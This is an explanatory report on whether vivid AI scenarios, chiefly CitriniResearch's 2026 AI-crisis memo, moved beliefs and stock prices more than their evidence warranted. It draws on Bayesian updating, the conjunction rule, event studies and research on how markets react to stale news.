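# How vivid AI scenarios shift beliefs and prices beyond their evidential weight

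## Scenarios, forecasts and the weight of evidence

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a memo by the investment research firm CitriniResearch, describes an imagined economic crisis. Its narrator, writing in June 2028, looks back on two years in which artificial intelligence took over much office work, US unemployment rose to 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, fell 38% from its peak. The firm posted the memo on Sunday, February 22, 2026, and labeled it "a scenario, not a prediction". On Monday the real S&P 500 fell 1%, with software and cybersecurity companies among the sharpest losers, according to the Associated Press in *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). By Wednesday Bloomberg was suggesting, in *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), that a piece of fiction had, perhaps for the first time,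 helped push the market down.

Showing that the memo moved prices would not show that it moved them further than its content justified. The same distinction applies to the effects of vivid AI stories on public opinion and experts' forecasts. A large reaction can be reasonable, because readers may have learned something important. Calling a reaction excessive therefore requires a standard for how far a text should move a belief.

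### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a course of future events, with or without a probability. A forecast is a claim about the future with a stated probability and a way to tell whether it came true. CitriniResearch gave no probability in its memo. It wrote at the end that it was certain some of what it described would not materialize, but it didn't say which parts, so nobody can later judge the memo right or wrong.

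In *Fog of war*, the asset manager Aberdeen Investments takes up the same idea and describes a future in which AI replaces a wide range of service work, US unemployment reaches 10% and the Federal Reserve cuts its interest rate to zero. It gives this a 5% chance within three years. That is close to a forecast, because anyone can look up the unemployment rate, although people could still argue over whether AI had caused the rise.

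In this report, vividness means concrete, emotional or easily pictured detail that adds little or no evidence, such as the memo's product manager who loses a $180,000 job at Salesforce and ends up driving for Uber on $45,000. Narrative framing means presenting claims as a connected story instead of a list of facts or figures. Writers often use both at once, but either can occur without the other, as in a list of harrowing details or a dry chronicle of events.

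Evidential weight is how far a text should move a belief. The measure of it is the likelihood ratio, which comes from probability theory.

### Updating in odds form

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 10% belief corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

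odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates it with medical screening, where the ratio for a positive result is the test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. A test that detects 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones has a ratio of 9. If a test comes back positive for everybody, the ratio is 1, and a positive result should not change the doctor's opinion, however alarming it seems.

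Now let the evidence be the fact that someone has published a detailed story of an AI-driven crash. An author can write that story whether or not the crash is coming. So the story's mere existence has a likelihood ratio near 1, and any weight the text has must lie in the facts and arguments it contains. The ratio need not be exactly 1, since writers take their cues from real trends. Suppose such a memo would appear in 90% of the worlds that are heading for a crash and in 75% of those that are not. The ratio is then 0.90 / 0.75, or 1.2. For a reader who started at 10%, the calculation runs:

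1/9 × 1.2 ≈ 0.133, and 0.133 / 1.133 ≈ 11.8%

The belief should rise by less than two percentage points.

One exception is when the author's own opinion is informative. If a central banker known for caution published a story about a banking collapse, readers could reasonably infer that the banker was worried and perhaps had private reasons to be. They would be treating the story as testimony about the banker's views, which an author declines to give by labeling a story "a scenario, not a prediction".

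The same arithmetic can be run backward to find how strong the evidence would have to be to justify a change of mind. *odds technical explanation*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which a probability rises from 1/3 to 4/5. The odds go from 1:2 to 4:1, so the evidence must have had a likelihood ratio of 8. If a reader goes from 10% to 25% after finishing a scenario about a crash, the odds have tripled. The reader has treated the text as if it were three times as probable in a world where the crash is coming as in one where it isn't, and others can dispute that ratio.

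Evidential weight also depends on who is reading. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a statement that something "is evidence" always refers implicitly to what a particular person already believes. A figure on private lending to software companies may be new to a schoolteacher but stale news, meaning information that was already public when it was republished, to a credit analyst who has known it for a year. For the analyst, its ratio is 1. This matters a good deal for stock prices because many of the people who set them read such figures for a living.

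### The conjunction rule

A scenario usually combines several events. Under the conjunction rule, two events together can never be more probable than either one alone, so adding an event to a scenario can never make it more probable. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) explain in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that this is because the possibilities in which both events happen are a subset of the possibilities in which one of them does. The rule holds whether or not the events influence each other.

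A story might have five steps: AI agents improve, firms cut office staff, the dismissed workers spend less, software companies default on their loans, and house prices fall. If each step is 80% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened, the probability that the story is still on track is 80% after the first step, then 64%, 51%, 41% and finally 33%. The whole story has only about a one in three chance of happening, even though each step looks likely.

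Readers can easily come away from such a story with 80% in mind instead of 33%. They have already pictured the defaults by the time they reach the falling house prices, so they naturally ask how likely the fall is given those defaults. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people anchor on this conditional estimate when they judge the probability of cause and effect together. Their example is a lawyer who fills in guesses about a suspect's motive. The guesses can make the case more coherent and convincing, although they can only lower its probability.

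The 33% is the probability of the exact path, however, and its last event is more likely than that because house prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. If they fall in one in ten of the cases where the chain breaks somewhere, the total probability of a fall is about 39%. So the improbability of a detailed story is a poor reason to reject its ending. Support for one part of a story is also a poor reason to accept the whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* describes how a speaker presents a package of strange ideas, supports one of them, and leaves the audience feeling that the whole package has gained support. He recommends asking how anyone knows each detail separately.

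A commenter on the essay objected that people who write detailed futures usually mean that something like them will happen, and use specifics because many readers find abstractions hard to follow. That fairly describes most scenarios, but it means the probability belongs to the broader claim. Unless the author states that claim, readers have to guess how much of the detail they may drop. Tversky and Kahneman see legitimate uses for scenarios, which can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or set bounds on a probability. But they call it "highly misleading" to rely on scenarios as the main instrument for estimating probabilities.

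### Facts, arguments and presentation

A text can change a belief by supplying facts the reader lacked. CitriniResearch's memo mentions that the investors who bought the customer service software company Zendesk in 2022 borrowed $5 billion on the assumption that its subscription revenue would keep recurring. A reader who didn't know that lenders made such loans has a reason to update their beliefs. The memo's news headlines from 2026 and 2027 look much like these facts, but CitriniResearch made them up, so they provide no evidence.

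A text can also supply an argument the reader had not considered. Many software companies charge per user, so a customer that lays off 15% of its staff will cancel 15% of its licenses, and the layoffs that raise the customer's profits will reduce the software company's revenue. A reader might have known both facts for years without connecting them. A good argument can rightly change people's minds because, unlike an ideal reasoner, they have not already worked out every implication of what they know. Such arguments still deserve some discount, since a skilled writer can find arguments for many conclusions, and a scenario tends to include those that advance its plot.

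The last way a scenario can shift beliefs is through presentation alone, when the same facts and arguments persuade readers more because they are told as a gripping story. Any extra shift this causes exceeds the evidence, because the story is equally likely to be well written whether or not the crash is coming. People can also overreact to the facts and arguments themselves, but to show that, we must first establish how much their beliefs should have changed.

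The reader who rose from 10% to 25% updated by an implied ratio of 3. If the memo's facts and arguments together deserved a ratio of 1.2, the remaining factor of 2.5 must come from presentation or from a misjudgment of the content. But nobody can look up the 1.2. Experimenters can get around this with a same-content control, a text with the same facts and arguments as a scenario but without the story. One group reads the scenario and another reads the control. Because both groups receive the same facts and arguments, a difference in their beliefs should come from the presentation, whatever the content is worth.

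Most studies cannot fully separate the effect of presentation from the effect of an argument new to the reader. Much of what holds a story together is causal explanation, which is a form of argument. An experimenter who reduces the software example to "layoffs rise" and "software revenue falls" removes the reason one leads to the other, but putting the reason back makes the list start to read like a story again. Some readers have also never considered the outcome, and they learn that it could happen by picturing it.

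### Reading a belief from a price

Researchers can ask participants in an experiment for a probability, but they have to infer a stock market's from prices. Suppose investors think a crisis would halve the value of a software company and has a 10% chance of happening. Leaving aside interest and the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk, the shares should trade at 95% of what they would be worth with no crisis in prospect. If the probability rises to 11.8%, the price should drop by about 0.9%. If it rises to 25%, the price should drop by almost 8%. The size of a price move is therefore evidence of how much beliefs changed, if researchers can isolate the part of the move that the text caused.

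Economists use event studies to compare a stock's return around an event with the return expected without it. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, split the observed return into a normal return, which a model predicts, and an abnormal return, which is the remainder.

The prediction commonly comes from the market model, which *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya, Paudyal and Sreesing, 2023) explains for beginners. The researcher takes a year or two of daily returns from before the event and fits a line relating the stock's return to a broad index's return. If the line shows no drift in the stock and a 1.2% move for every 1% move in the index, the stock's expected return is −1.2% on a day when the index falls 1%. If the stock falls 5% that day, its abnormal return is −3.8%. A simpler variant subtracts the index's return from the stock's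 and gives −4%.

Ekkayokkaya and colleagues stress that the event date must be the day the news first reaches the market as a surprise, and that the window should be as short as possible because every added day brings noise. A memo posted on a Sunday fits both conditions well, since Monday is the first day of trading. But the textbook chapter *Event Studies* requires that no other news overlap the window, and on that Monday the Associated Press also pointed to President Trump's new tariffs.

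The effect of a single text is harder to measure when the text may have moved the whole market. If the memo pulled down the index itself, the market model counts that part of the fall as expected and understates the effect. Fifty software stocks that fall on the same day are also far from fifty independent observations. Kothari and Warner warn that treating them as independent makes the estimated error too small, so the result looks more certain than it is. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, add that an imperfect model of expected returns does the most harm in volatile periods, over long horizons, and when the timing of the event is related to market conditions. Authors who write about an AI crash while AI stocks are already falling have quite possibly chosen that moment because of the fall.

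Even a clean abnormal return measures only the size of a reaction. MacKinlay (1997), in a standard reference on the method, assumes that markets are rational and that prices reflect an event's effects immediately. Under that assumption, the price move equals the value of the news, so overreaction cannot occur. To test for overreaction, researchers look at later price moves. Economists often read a reversal, a later move that undoes an earlier one, as a sign that the first move went too far.

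That reading is reasonable but could be wrong, because the stock may have recovered on good news that arrived in the meantime. The longer the researcher waits for a recovery, the more the answer depends on the assumed normal return, so the test of the market's judgment also tests the model of normal returns. Kothari and Warner call this the joint-test problem and add that tests over long horizons have low power, so they can easily miss a reversal that did occur. A price that stays down is also ambiguous, because investors can keep making the same mistake for months.

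## The February 2026 stock sell-off and the Citrini scenario

James van Geelen founded CitriniResearch, a small firm, in 2023, and its newsletter became the top finance publication on Substack after it identified promising investments in AI and weight-loss drugs early, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* (eFinancialCareers) describes his co-author, Alap Shah, as an AI entrepreneur and investor based in Florida. Readers who knew the firm's record had some reason to treat the memo as testimony, even though it was labeled a scenario.

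### How the imagined crisis unfolds

Citrini (2026) formatted the memo as an ordinary client note. The real date at the top is crossed out, with June 30, 2028 next to it. The memo includes invented headlines attributed to Bloomberg, Reuters and the *Financial Times*, and its narrator recalls conversations with a friend and a corporate buyer.

The story starts from a real development, the improvement of AI coding tools in late 2025. Companies find they can build their own versions of the software they rent, or at least threaten to, and one renews a contract at a 30% discount. Software firms respond by laying off staff and spending the savings on AI. Other companies with large office payrolls do the same.

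In the scenario, consumers have AI agents by 2027 that compare every price before buying. Delivery apps, travel sites and insurers lose the customers who used to return out of habit. The agents also avoid the 2–3% fee on card purchases by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. Mastercard's shares drop 9% in a day, and American Express suffers even more because its cardholders are also losing their jobs.

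In Citrini's scenario, people who lose well-paid jobs spend less, so companies that sell to them earn less and buy more AI to protect their profits. Citrini calls this "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake". The damage then spreads to the financial system through private credit, which is direct lending to companies by investment funds. These funds have lent heavily to software firms, using money from life insurers that the funds' managers own. Zendesk defaults in September 2027, and stocks crash in November. By June 2028 the narrator is worried about the $13 trillion of US home mortgages. If those loans go bad too, the narrator expects the fall in stocks to deepen from 38% to nearly 57%.

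The economist Noah Smith points out in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* (2026) that the memo contains two theses, one about which businesses AI will damage and the other about how that damage will affect the whole economy. An investor could sell DoorDash because of the first thesis while thinking the second is nonsense.

### Monday and Tuesday

Citrini posted the memo at 2:22 p.m. New York time on Sunday, about 19 hours before the stock market opened on Monday, which gave investors plenty of time to read it. The social media post that launched it drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*.

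The market nevertheless opened calmly on Monday, according to *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026), a commentary that the brokerage Interactive Brokers published at midday that day. Stock futures had fallen enough overnight to reverse Friday's gains, but they recovered somewhat as American traders woke up. The S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose. Then software stocks began to fall, and financial stocks followed.

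The Dow Jones Industrial Average closed the day down more than 800 points, or 1.7%, while the S&P 500 lost 1% and the Nasdaq 1.1%, as Beams reported in *Report on impact of AI triggers market turmoil* (2026). IGV, an exchange-traded fund that holds software stocks, fell 5% to its lowest price in a year, and American Express fell 7.7%, according to the financial data company Fintool (2026). IBM lost 13% in its worst day since 2000.

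On Tuesday the S&P 500 rose 0.8%, as Rennison reported in *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street* (2026). That left it only about 0.2% below Friday's close. Expedia, which had lost 7% on Monday, gained 5%. But IBM rose only 3%, which left it about 10% below Friday's price, and the software company Datadog recovered even less of its loss.

The rebound reversed nearly all of the index's loss but barely reversed the losses of some of the hardest-hit companies. On Tuesday, the AI company Anthropic also said it planned to build partnerships with existing businesses. Claims Journal credits that news with helping the rebound, so the recovery is weak evidence that investors had overreacted on Monday.

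The flat opening makes it harder to blame the memo for the whole fall. If traders had read it on Sunday and found it alarming, they should have sold at the opening bell. Something else may have happened on Monday morning, or the memo may have reached most traders later, through news coverage. Sosnick had never heard of Citrini before that day and was relying on articles about the memo because he had not been able to read it. Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller dismissed its gloom on Tuesday but admitted that he had not read it "deeply". If many traders had not read it closely either, Monday's prices reflected a reaction to headlines about the memo as much as to the memo itself.

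An index can also open flat while some of its stocks fall sharply, so the prices of DoorDash and American Express in the first minutes of trading would be a better test than the S&P 500.

### What else was happening

The Supreme Court had just ruled that President Trump could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs. He responded with a 10% tariff under a different law, then raised it to 15% a day later, over the weekend. The economist Paul Krugman adds in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the European Union had suspended consideration of its trade deal with the United States and that people feared an American attack on Iran. Gold, which investors buy when frightened, rose sharply on Monday.

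Sosnick noted that only utilities, energy, health care and consumer staples rose that day. He suggested that investors were choosing companies that benefit from AI spending or seem safe from AI. But investors traditionally favor three of those four sectors after bad news of any kind, so a tariff scare would explain the pattern about as well. Tariffs are a weaker explanation for American Express's loss of more than 7% on a day when the S&P 500 lost 1%.

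Software stocks had already fallen sharply. On February 2, Anthropic released a plug-in that helps its Claude software review contracts and draft nondisclosure agreements. Technology stocks lost $285 billion in value over the next 24 hours, according to *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026). The sell-off became known as the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), the business of renting software by subscription. *Outpacing Change* (Esposito, 2026), a letter to clients of the trading firm Citadel Securities, reports that by February 17 the average SaaS stock had fallen 38% in 12 months, even though the companies' recurring revenue had grown about 16%.

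The selling had also spread beyond software before Citrini wrote anything. Sosnick lists insurance brokers, wealth managers, real estate brokers and logistics companies, which had been hit in turn over the preceding weeks. Some of these moves were hard to justify even though real news had prompted them. When OpenAI approved several insurance apps for ChatGPT in mid-February, shares in corporate insurance brokers fell steeply, but the fund manager CCLA (2026) pointed out that the apps dealt with car and home policies. Investors were already selling before they checked whether the news affected the companies.

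All this makes Monday's falls less remarkable than they look. Barclays analysts quoted by Rennison found that over six weeks individual stocks had moved on average nearly seven times as much as the S&P 500. An event study must judge an abnormal return against the usual size of a stock's moves, and large moves were common in those weeks. One trading desk told clients that Monday's "indiscriminate selling" resembled what it had been seeing for months.

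Many investors had bet on the decline by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. According to a separate Fintool (2026) page, hedge funds had made $24 billion this way from software stocks in 2026, and short sales amounted to 19% of IGV, close to a record. Short sellers therefore had an interest in spreading bad news about software, although that doesn't show that they spread the memo. Their bets do show that many professionals already took the threat to software seriously.

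Smith attributes IBM's fall to a separate event, Anthropic's announcement that its models could work with COBOL, a decades-old programming language that many banks still run on mainframe computers. IBM earns money from maintaining such systems. Smith also notes that cybersecurity stocks had fallen a few days earlier, after Anthropic's models found a batch of security flaws. Citrini's memo doesn't mention IBM or any cybersecurity company.

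### Did the companies in the memo fall further?

If the memo caused the selling, the companies Citrini named should have fallen further than similar companies it didn't name. The table compares the reported falls for February 23. Most come from Fintool, Rennison and PE Insights' *Software reset prompts recalibration across private equity portfolios*, which relays data from the *Financial Times*. The DoorDash figure and the second figures for Mastercard and American Express come from a reader who discussed the memo on LessWrong that day, possibly before the market closed.

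| Business | Named in the memo | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| Software and computing | ServiceNow −4.6%, Salesforce −5.3% | Adobe −4.8%, Workday −6%, Docusign −7.4%, Intuit −8.0%, Zscaler −9.9%, CrowdStrike −10.1%, Datadog −11%, IBM −13% |
| Private credit and buyouts | Blue Owl −3%, Apollo and Blackstone at least −5%, KKR −9% | Ares at least −5% |
| Cards and payments | Mastercard −3.7% or −5.8%, American Express −7.7% or −7.2% | No figures |
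| Consumer platforms | DoorDash −6.6% | Expedia −7% |

The prediction fails for software companies. ServiceNow features prominently in the memo, which invents an earnings report and an 18% share-price drop for it, yet its actual shares fell slightly less than the IGV fund. Salesforce, which appears only as the product manager's former employer, fell about as much as the fund. The unnamed companies in the right-hand column fell more than both, but reporters tend to list a day's biggest losers, so the column exaggerates how badly unnamed software companies did. The fund is a fairer comparison, and it gives no sign that being named in the memo made a stock fall further.

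Some coverage gave the impression that Citrini had named stocks it hadn't. Small (2026), in the *Entrepreneur* article *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, states that many stocks named in the memo fell sharply, then immediately turns to Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, none of which Citrini named.

The evidence that the memo moved prices is stronger outside software. Smith finds DoorDash's fall especially telling. He argues that programmers could easily have copied the app before AI, and that the company profits from having arrived first and built a network of customers, restaurants and drivers. A product announcement that day would not obviously have hurt DoorDash, but Citrini had called it "the poster child" for businesses that depend on habit. The memo also featured American Express prominently. A proper test would compare these companies with delivery and card companies that Citrini left out,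 but there are few of those because it named most of the large ones.

Even a complete list of unnamed companies would be an imperfect control, because Citrini described whole industries, including travel booking and tax preparation. Someone who believed the memo could have sold Expedia or Intuit without seeing either name. If named and unnamed companies fell equally, the memo might have had no effect, or it might have frightened investors about entire sectors. MSCI's *Markets in Focus* (2026) reports that the software sell-off of early 2026 was an industry-wide repricing, with little distinction between individual stocks.

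### The nearest thing to an event study

Nobody appears to have published an event study of the memo itself. The closest is in Gong's *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which examines how announcements about AI's abilities affected 31 companies. Eight of them, including IBM, sell services for old computer systems, 16 are banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems, and seven are software and infrastructure firms that serve as the benchmark.

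Gong centered the main test on February 24 to study the COBOL news. The window covers one trading day on either side, so it includes Monday, February 23, the day of the sell-off. Over the three days, the service companies had an average abnormal return of −6.4% and the financial companies −2.6%. Gong does not report February 23 separately because it overlaps with this window.

Gong reasoned that cheaper modernization of old systems should hurt the firms that sell it and could help the firms that buy it, but the buyers, a group of financial companies, fell anyway. The group includes American Express and Capital One, which Citrini named as victims, so the memo could account for part of the drop. However, the same group had an abnormal return of −3.1% around March 5, when there was no Citrini memo, and negative abnormal returns for financial companies were not unusual in those weeks.

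The benchmark may also hide part of the memo's effect, because it includes ServiceNow, Salesforce, Adobe and Intuit, which all fell by roughly 5% to 8% on Monday. The study is sound evidence that investors distinguished between kinds of company after news about AI, but it cannot separate Citrini's effect from Anthropic's.

Prices over the next month don't settle the matter either. The S&P 500 finished February down only 0.87%, according to Fundstrat's *Software in Focus as Stocks Put February in Rear-View Mirror* (2026). According to CCLA, an index of software and services stocks was still down 20% for the year on March 16. Kahn reports that by late March software stocks had recovered part of their losses and were about 8% below their end-of-January level. The software figures cover the whole sector, so they are little help in judging whether the companies in the memo recovered faster than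 others. War also broke out in the Middle East in early March and drove up oil prices, so any later recovery or decline is hard to trace to the February memo.

### News, or a reminder?

Krugman, who compared the episode to Orson Welles's radio play about a Martian invasion, argues that the memo contained no news and rattled investors because they were already uneasy. Smith thinks the analysts who follow Visa and Mastercard had probably considered AI before a blogger wrote a science fiction story about it. He suspects that traders read the memo, got scared and sold the stocks it mentioned. Jim Reid, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, said the argument "leans heavily on narrative and emotion rather than hard evidence", but added that it could still turn out to be right.

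The memo's thesis was already in circulation. Five minutes before the market opened on Monday, *AI Disruption Is Reshaping Software* (Cingari, 2026) reported a warning from Jordi Visser, an analyst at 22V Research, that AI would reshape software companies, credit markets and employment. The article does not draw on Citrini's story, and Visser had made his case in a video. Investors who followed this debate would already have known much of what was in the memo.

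The opposing view is that investors knew the individual facts but had neglected the connections between them. Citrini described its subject as "relatively underexplored", and some of the connections were real. A few weeks later, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reported that private credit funds' loans to SaaS companies had grown from almost $8 billion in 2015 to more than $500 billion by the end of 2025, or 19% of all their direct loans (BIS, 2026). An analyst who covers payment companies might well have known little about this. If the memo prompted such people to look into it, some selling was a reasonable response to what they learned.

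But BIS also found that investors had begun to price in the danger months earlier. Software stocks fell almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026. Over the same period, shares of business development companies, publicly traded funds that lend to private firms, fell by about 10%. The funds with the most software loans did around 5 percentage points worse than those with the fewest. Investors may still have underestimated the risk.

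Whether they underestimated it depends partly on whether Citrini's economics is sound. Citadel Securities published the most detailed rebuttal, by its strategist Frank Flight. As Lichtenberg recounts, Flight first noted that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that workers' daily use of AI was holding steady. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and Flight saw no reason why AI's ability to improve itself should make businesses adopt it as fast as it improves. He also said Citrini had overlooked how the price of computing power would limit automation. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power, which would raise its price, and companies would stop replacing people once the computers cost more than the workers.

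Flight's central objection was that total demand would collapse only if labor income vanished and the owners of capital spent almost nothing. When a technology lets firms produce more at lower cost, prices fall and profits rise. Lower prices leave consumers with more to spend, and the owners of the profits spend them, invest them or pay them in tax. Krugman reached a similar conclusion, except that if the people and firms that lose from AI carry heavy debts, they could be forced to cut spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He saw no evidence of such debts.

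That exception is close to the story Citrini told, with its indebted software companies and homeowners. The BIS figures show that the software debt exists, but at $500 billion it is small beside a $13 trillion mortgage market. The figures don't show that well-paid homeowners are about to default. The columnist Robert Armstrong, who leaned toward Flight's side, raised a milder version of Citrini's worry. In Britain during the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period economists call the Engels' pause. Analysts at the Bank of America Institute had noticed that recent gains in American productivity were also going mainly to profits. A long squeeze on wages is much more plausible than a crash within two years, but it would not produce Citrini's numbers.

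Flight's rebuttal is persuasive against the scenario's 10.2% unemployment and 38% fall in stocks, but it is less relevant to Monday's prices. If investors had expected an economic collapse, they should have sold almost everything, yet the S&P 500 fell just 1%. They sold software, payment and delivery companies, as they would if they accepted Smith's first thesis, about damaged business models, and ignored the second. Lower prices for consumers would still hurt DoorDash's shareholders if they came out of DoorDash's fees.

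The memo probably contributed to the selling, especially of payment and delivery stocks, but nobody has measured by how much. There is also no agreement on how much its arguments should have moved prices. It is therefore plausible but unproven that investors overreacted to the memo.

### The stories nobody remembers

The Citrini memo became famous as the text that moved the market, which is a poor reason to choose it as an example. Smith observes that a big post about AI goes viral every couple of weeks. Suppose software stocks have a terrible day once every 20 trading days, and ten such posts appear over five months. The chance that a terrible day immediately follows at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even if no trader reads any of the posts. Journalists could then connect that post to the crash, and they would have no reason to write about the other nine.

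Some of the memo's 19 million views may also be a result of the sell-off, because someone who saw DoorDash drop on Monday and wanted to know why would have found the memo in the headlines and clicked on it. More people probably read a frightening memo when markets are already nervous, so the most widely read texts will tend to appear just before bad days even if they don't cause them.

The obvious comparison to Citrini's memo is *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer that went viral a couple of weeks earlier. Smith mentions it as the previous example of the type and describes no effect on prices. If it had no effect, it would be a useful null result, but Sosnick thought investors had reacted to a recent essay that likened the spread of AI to the onset of Covid, which appears to be Shumer's. Software stocks were falling for much of that month, so it would be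 easy to attribute a drop to the essay whether or not the essay caused it. A fair test would first rank AI essays by how many people read them before the market next opened, and only then look at the prices.

A scenario can look like the cause of a sell-off just because of when it was published. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, came out on April 3, 2025, while stocks were crashing after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. The tariffs were so plainly the cause that nobody seriously suspected the scenario. If it had come out on a day when software stocks fell 5% for no clear reason, people could easily have blamed it.

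## Market studies of old, false and genuine news

The February sell-off is hard to judge because nobody agrees on how far Citrini's memo should have moved prices. Economists have studied simpler cases, in which an article only repeated old facts or a report turned out to be false. In those cases prices should have moved little or not at all, which gives researchers a baseline for judging the actual move.

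### EntreMed and the front page

Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev describe the best-known case in *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (2001). EntreMed was a small biotechnology company with rights to experimental drugs that had shrunk tumors in mice by cutting off the tumors' blood supply. On Sunday, May 3, 1998, the *New York Times* ran a front-page article about the research. EntreMed's shares had closed at $12.063 on Friday. They opened at $85 on Monday and closed near $52, a gain of about 330%. They stayed above $30 for the next three weeks. Other biotechnology stocks rose too.

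*Nature* had published the finding more than five months earlier, in November 1997, and the *Times* had reported it then, less prominently.

The opening price of 85 looks like a clear mistake, since anyone who bought at it had lost almost 40% by the close. The lasting part of the rise is harder to interpret. Prices of 12 and above 30 cannot both be right given the same facts, so at least one was wrong, but it may have been the price before the article appeared. If few investors had read the *Nature* paper or understood what it meant for EntreMed, the shares had been too cheap, and investors corrected the error after the front-page article.

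The article itself may also have justified some of the rise in price. It quoted eminent scientists whose excitement about the drugs was a form of testimony, and publicity can help a small company raise money and find partners. In November 1998 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that other laboratories had failed to reproduce the results, and the shares fell 24% in a day to about $25. That was still twice the price before the *Times* article, and the fall followed real bad news, so the fall doesn't show whether investors had overreacted in May.

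The EntreMed case therefore shows that prominent coverage can move a price for weeks with hardly any new facts, but not that the higher price was wrong. The case is famous because the move was so extreme, and most newspaper articles about old science have no such effect.

### Stale news across the whole market

Paul Tetlock avoided the problem of picking a famous case by studying ordinary news about thousands of firms. In *All the News That's Fit to Reprint* (2011), he defined a story's staleness as its similarity to the previous ten stories about the same firm. He measured similarity as the share of two stories' distinct words that appear in both, so if they use 200 distinct words between them and have 50 in common, they are 25% similar.

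Share prices responded less to stale stories than to fresh ones, so investors recognized much of the old news as old. But when a stock moved on the day of a stale story, it tended to reverse over the following week. Individual investors traded more aggressively on news when it was stale, and the reversal was larger in stocks that individuals traded heavily. Tetlock concluded that individual investors overreact to stale information and push prices away from their proper level for a few days.

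This is better evidence of overreaction than the EntreMed case because good and bad luck should roughly cancel out over so many stories. But the result is an average, and most stale stories cause only small moves.

### Old facts in a new combination

Averaging an article's word overlap with earlier stories can mislead, because an article that copies one story and has nothing in common with another scores about 50%, the same as an article that shares only its background paragraphs with both and is otherwise new reporting. Fedyk and Hodson (2019), in *When Can the Market Identify Old News?*, instead measured how much of an article had appeared in at least one of the five most similar stories about the same firm over the previous three days. They called an article old if that share was at least 60%. They classed an old article as a reprint if a single earlier story accounted for at least 80%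 of the old material, and as a recombination otherwise.

In one of their examples, from October 2012, one news service reported that the drug company Celgene would work with a smaller firm, VentiRx, and Bloomberg reported that Celgene had an option to buy VentiRx. A third outlet then combined both facts in one story. That story contained no new information, but no single earlier story had included both facts.

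Fedyk and Hodson recruited 41 finance professionals, many from banks and investment firms such as Goldman Sachs and Fidelity, to test whether they notice the difference. Each participant saw 40 headlines, half of them about one of two invented companies, and had ten seconds to rate how new each headline was on a seven-point scale. The five most accurate participants earned a $90 bonus. The reprints and recombinations were equally old, with 81% of their words taken from earlier headlines.

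Participants gave genuinely new headlines an average novelty rating of 4.52, recombinations 3.03 and reprints 2.61. Of the 36 people who finished, 72% rated the recombinations as newer than the reprints, and 19% did the opposite. The gap between recombinations and reprints is modest and only just statistically significant, and participants clearly recognized that the recombinations were mostly old. Ten seconds per headline is a fair approximation of the pace on a busy trading desk, but not of how an investor reads a memo with a whole day to spare.

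The researchers then studied 17 million articles that appeared on Bloomberg terminals between 2000 and 2014. When an extra 10% of a firm's news was old, its abnormal return on the next trading day was 0.08 percentage points smaller in either direction. When 10% of a firm's news changed from reprints to recombinations, the abnormal return was 0.13 points larger.

If the larger move came from investors seeing connections they had missed, the new price should last. So Fedyk and Hodson looked at returns over the following three days, one week and two weeks. In every window, moves after recombinations reversed more than moves after reprints, which suggests overreaction on average. In the published version, Fedyk and Hodson (2023) add that the effect holds regardless of the tone of the news or how much attention investors were paying.

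Investors also seem to be getting better at ignoring plain repetition, but not at spotting recombination. The reaction to old news in general shrank over the 14 years, while the extra reaction to recombinations grew from nothing detectable in 2001 to 0.18 points in 2014.

The reasoning behind these reversal tests has a simple algebraic form in Alzahrani (2026), in *Say, Echo, Do*, a theoretical model of markets in which the media repeat what institutions have already stated. For a single message, it comes to this:

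expected later return = κ × (warranted weight − actual weight) × message

The message is positive for good news and negative for bad news. The warranted weight is how strongly the price should respond to the message, and the actual weight is how strongly it does. The factor κ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as informed traders correct prices more forcefully. A text that only repeats others has a warranted weight of zero, so if investors give it any weight, the later return has the opposite sign to the message. For example, the price should recover after falling on repeated bad news.

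Alzahrani simulated 29 markets but did not test the model on real market data. Repeated stories predicted a reversal in every simulated market. The simulated investors responded to every article by design, so this result confirms that the method can detect a reversal but doesn't show that real investors cause one.

Recombination is the closest match in this research to an AI scenario. Citrini's memo, for example, combined facts that specialists in different fields already knew. If the resemblance holds, a scenario should move prices more than repeating familiar warnings would, and part of the move should reverse within about two weeks.

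However, a scenario adds invented events and causal arguments to the old facts. Fedyk and Hodson's method compares a text's words with only three days of coverage of one firm, so it might well classify a memo like Citrini's as novel.

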